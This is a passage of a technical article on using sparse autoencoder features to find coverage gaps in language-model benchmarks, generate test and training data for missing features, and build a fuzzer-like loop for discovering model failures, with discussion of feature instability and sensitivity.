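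Each concept's score in a benchmark is its total activation divided by the average for all concepts, and its overall score is the average over the ten benchmarks. With Llama's autoencoder, which has about 65,000 features, 314 concepts were missing from all ten benchmarks. Many of these concern how an assistant talks about itself, such as explaining its limits or why it needs more information. English Premier League football was among the best-covered concepts.

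All but one of the benchmarks missed at least 30% of the concepts. This is often harmless, because a mathematics test has no reason to include questions about football. A more useful finding is that AGI Eval, a reasoning benchmark, had no questions that activated a concept about assessing evidence thoroughly and objectively. Some gaps are easy to check by hand. Compilers and computer security were among the least covered concepts in SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, and none of the 12 projects it draws on is a compiler or a security tool.

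To find concepts on which a model does badly, Bohacek and colleagues weight its score on each question by how active the concept is there:

`score on a concept = sum of (question score × activation) / sum of activations`

If a concept has an activation of 3 on a question the model gets right and 1 on a question it gets wrong, its score is 3/4. Llama's lowest-scoring concepts included politely refusing requests, cooking times, palindromes and the addition sign. The researchers dropped a random fifth of the questions in each of 100 trials, and the scores barely changed.

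Stable scores don't show that the concepts caused the errors. A concept may just appear in hard questions, as Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge. They also count a concept as a gap only if its score is close to zero, yet they found more than 8,000 gaps in Llama. Many of these concepts may be active in only a few questions, since a concept that appears in one question scores zero if the model gets that question wrong. For some of the other models, they sensibly listed only example concepts that appear in at least 50 questions. Because a single wrong answer activates many features, the 8,000 gaps could also come from far fewer faults.

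They followed up one gap with an experiment. Qwen3-4B had scored badly on a concept labelled "Foreign languages, names", so they wrote a logic question about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model answered correctly in 8 of the 10 runs without names and 3 of the 10 with them. If the names had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The experiment used only one question and didn't try English names, so names of any kind might have confused the model.

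### Writing data for missing features

Bohacek and colleagues left the creation of new test questions to future work. Li and colleagues had a language model write texts for missing features, but used them to train models:

1. They compared a small starting dataset with the reference texts and listed the relevant features that only the reference texts activated.
2. For each missing feature, they gave the language model its description and asked for a few texts.
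3. The autoencoder measured how strongly each text activated the feature, and they picked one strong and one weak example.
4. They showed the language model both examples and asked for more texts like the strong one.
5. They kept the texts that activated the feature most.

For example, one feature responded to questions about whom to rob, and the language model wrote a new question about what to steal from a rich neighbour. The relevance check excluded another feature, which responded to the word "According".

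Li and colleagues compared their method with seven other ways of generating training data:

| Task | Baseline | Best other method | Missing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic requests (precision–recall score) | 39.0 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Predicting which answer people prefer (accuracy) | 62.9 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
| Following instructions (win rate, adjusted for length) | 1.8 | 11.3 | 20.3 |

The method also scored about 40 on two tests of steering a model's behaviour, while no other method of generating texts scored above 24. Its lead on toxic requests is less certain because the error ranges of the best two methods overlap. On instructions, 2,000 texts from this method worked about as well as 300,000 from an older one.

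New data might have improved the results regardless of which features it activated. To check this, Li and colleagues fixed the total at 200 texts and varied the share of missing features that the texts covered from 30% to 100%. The score for detecting toxic requests rose at each step, which is good evidence that variety mattered and not just the amount of data. Li and colleagues expect the method to work less well for complex reasoning, which may depend on several layers, because their autoencoder uses activations from only one.

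### A loop for finding failures

With a way to find missing features and a way to write texts for them, a tester can build a loop like a fuzzer's:

1. The tester picks a relevant feature that no test has activated.
2. A language model writes several inputs for it.
3. The tester runs the model under test on each input, and the autoencoder records which features are active.
4. An oracle checks the answers, and the tester saves the failures.
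5. The tester keeps any input that activates a new feature, marks all its features as covered and returns to step 1.

This loop starts from a specific coverage gap, unlike AFL. DeepXplore also starts from one when it targets an inactive unit, but the gap in this loop has a label that a language model can use.

Writing an input that activates a chosen feature can still be difficult. *ContextBench* (2025) compares ways of doing this with fluent text. One method, which searches automatically for suitable words, did better on most features when GPT-4o could use its results to write new candidates.

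No published study appears to have run this whole loop and counted the distinct failures it found, but several have done parts of it. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) had four image generators draw pictures from the captions of real photographs, then compared the concepts in the pictures with those in the photographs. The generators left out bird feeders and DVDs too often and added too many palm trees. This method finds failures by concept, but it doesn't use them to choose new captions.

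Other studies use features to sort failures already collected. *HalluSAE* (2026) links some features to particular kinds of false statement, such as changed numbers or swapped names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives a reason for caution. In a simple test of GPT-2, one feature was active almost exactly when the model failed, but switching it off gave no evidence that it caused the failures. Different features ranked highest when the researchers repeated the analysis with other random seeds.

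ProbeLLM counts groups of failures but doesn't use features to guide its search. Huang and colleagues found more groups in models with higher error rates (correlation 0.86) and took this as a sign that the count measures variety. But models with higher error rates could also have more groups simply because there are more failures to divide.

As with neuron coverage, a fair test of the loop needs a random baseline. The same language model would write equal numbers of inputs for missing features and for randomly chosen relevant features, and the tester would compare how many groups of failures each set triggered.

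### Concepts that are not on the list

A model may fail because it never learned a concept, as with the gaze-detection network that had no category for eyes looking at the middle. An autoencoder trained on the model's activations is then unlikely to find a feature for that concept, and without a feature the loop can't search for it. A list of topics written by people who know the subject would be a useful supplement.

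The list also depends on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on data from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. When each autoencoder had 131,000 features, only 30% were shared across runs. A tester could therefore reach full coverage on one list and still have gaps on another.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) found more agreement in 96 smaller autoencoders trained on GPT-2. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, but most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation. Removing them harmed the model's predictions less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many.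 A tester could train several autoencoders and count only the features that recur, which would probably lose little of importance.

A list of concepts can also be useful even if it isn't the only correct one. When Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model to detect toxic requests, features from a Llama model led to better training data than Qwen's own features did.

### Inputs that fit a label but do not activate the feature

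A feature labelled "harmful requests" may respond to only some harmful requests. To measure this, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model 15 snippets that activated a feature and asked it for ten similar texts. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of those ten texts that also activate it.

In autoencoders with 65,000 features, the average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94. With a million features, it fell to between 0.85 and 0.87. Larger autoencoders make finer distinctions, but their features miss more of the inputs they should respond to. Even among 1,347 features with clear meanings in one large autoencoder, 82 missed at least half of the new texts, including 23 that missed at least four in five.

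People compared 62 of the missed texts with the original snippets and judged 79% of them indistinguishable in meaning, against 83% for real snippets that had activated the feature, so the misses were not due to faults in the new texts.

These averages may be too optimistic for coverage, because Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and the features a test set misses are likely to be rare. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reworded texts while keeping their meaning and found that less common features often switched off. These features had a sensitivity of 0.650 in a small GPT-2 autoencoder and 0.585 in a larger one, while the most common features stayed above 0.95. The main cause was the number of features the autoencoder kept for each input, not the total number in its list. Even the less common features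 were active at least 0.5% of the time, so this study didn't test the rarest ones either.

If a feature's sensitivity were 0.2, three suitable inputs would have only a 49% chance of activating it at least once. The coverage score would often show a gap that the tests had already filled, and the loop would waste time on it. The tester should still run the model on inputs that don't activate the intended feature, because the model may fail on them for the same reason that the feature stayed off.

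Grouping related features would reduce the problem. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that, in image models, several features together matched a human concept better than any single feature did. A tester could count a concept as covered when any feature in its group is active, but this would miss differences within the group.

### Combinations of concepts

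Suppose the robot's first test is (7, 3) instead of the equal pairs, which activates "something is near" and "nearer on the left". The readings (5, 1) activate the same two features, so a fuzzer would discard them and miss the mistake. As with FFmpeg's slice numbers, the tests have covered the right item but not the value at which it fails. Dividing each feature's range into buckets, as AFL does with edge counts, would help because the first feature is 5 for one pair of readings and 3 for the other.

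Buckets don't help find failures that occur only when two concepts appear together. A chatbot may correctly answer questions about children and questions about alcohol, but give bad advice when a parent asks about a child's medicine that contains alcohol. Testing the two concepts separately would cover both features but miss this failure.

Bohacek and colleagues found gaps of this kind in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Cuba rarely occurred together with military conflict, and the Middle East rarely occurred together with historical events. A keyword search and a manual check confirmed that the benchmark had no questions on the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring.

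Covering every pair is impractical, since 65,536 features form more than two billion pairs. But 100 relevant features form only 4,950 pairs, and a language model could write tests for those in an afternoon. The tester could also start with pairs that occur in users' questions, because many other pairs, such as palindromes and bird feeders, will rarely matter.
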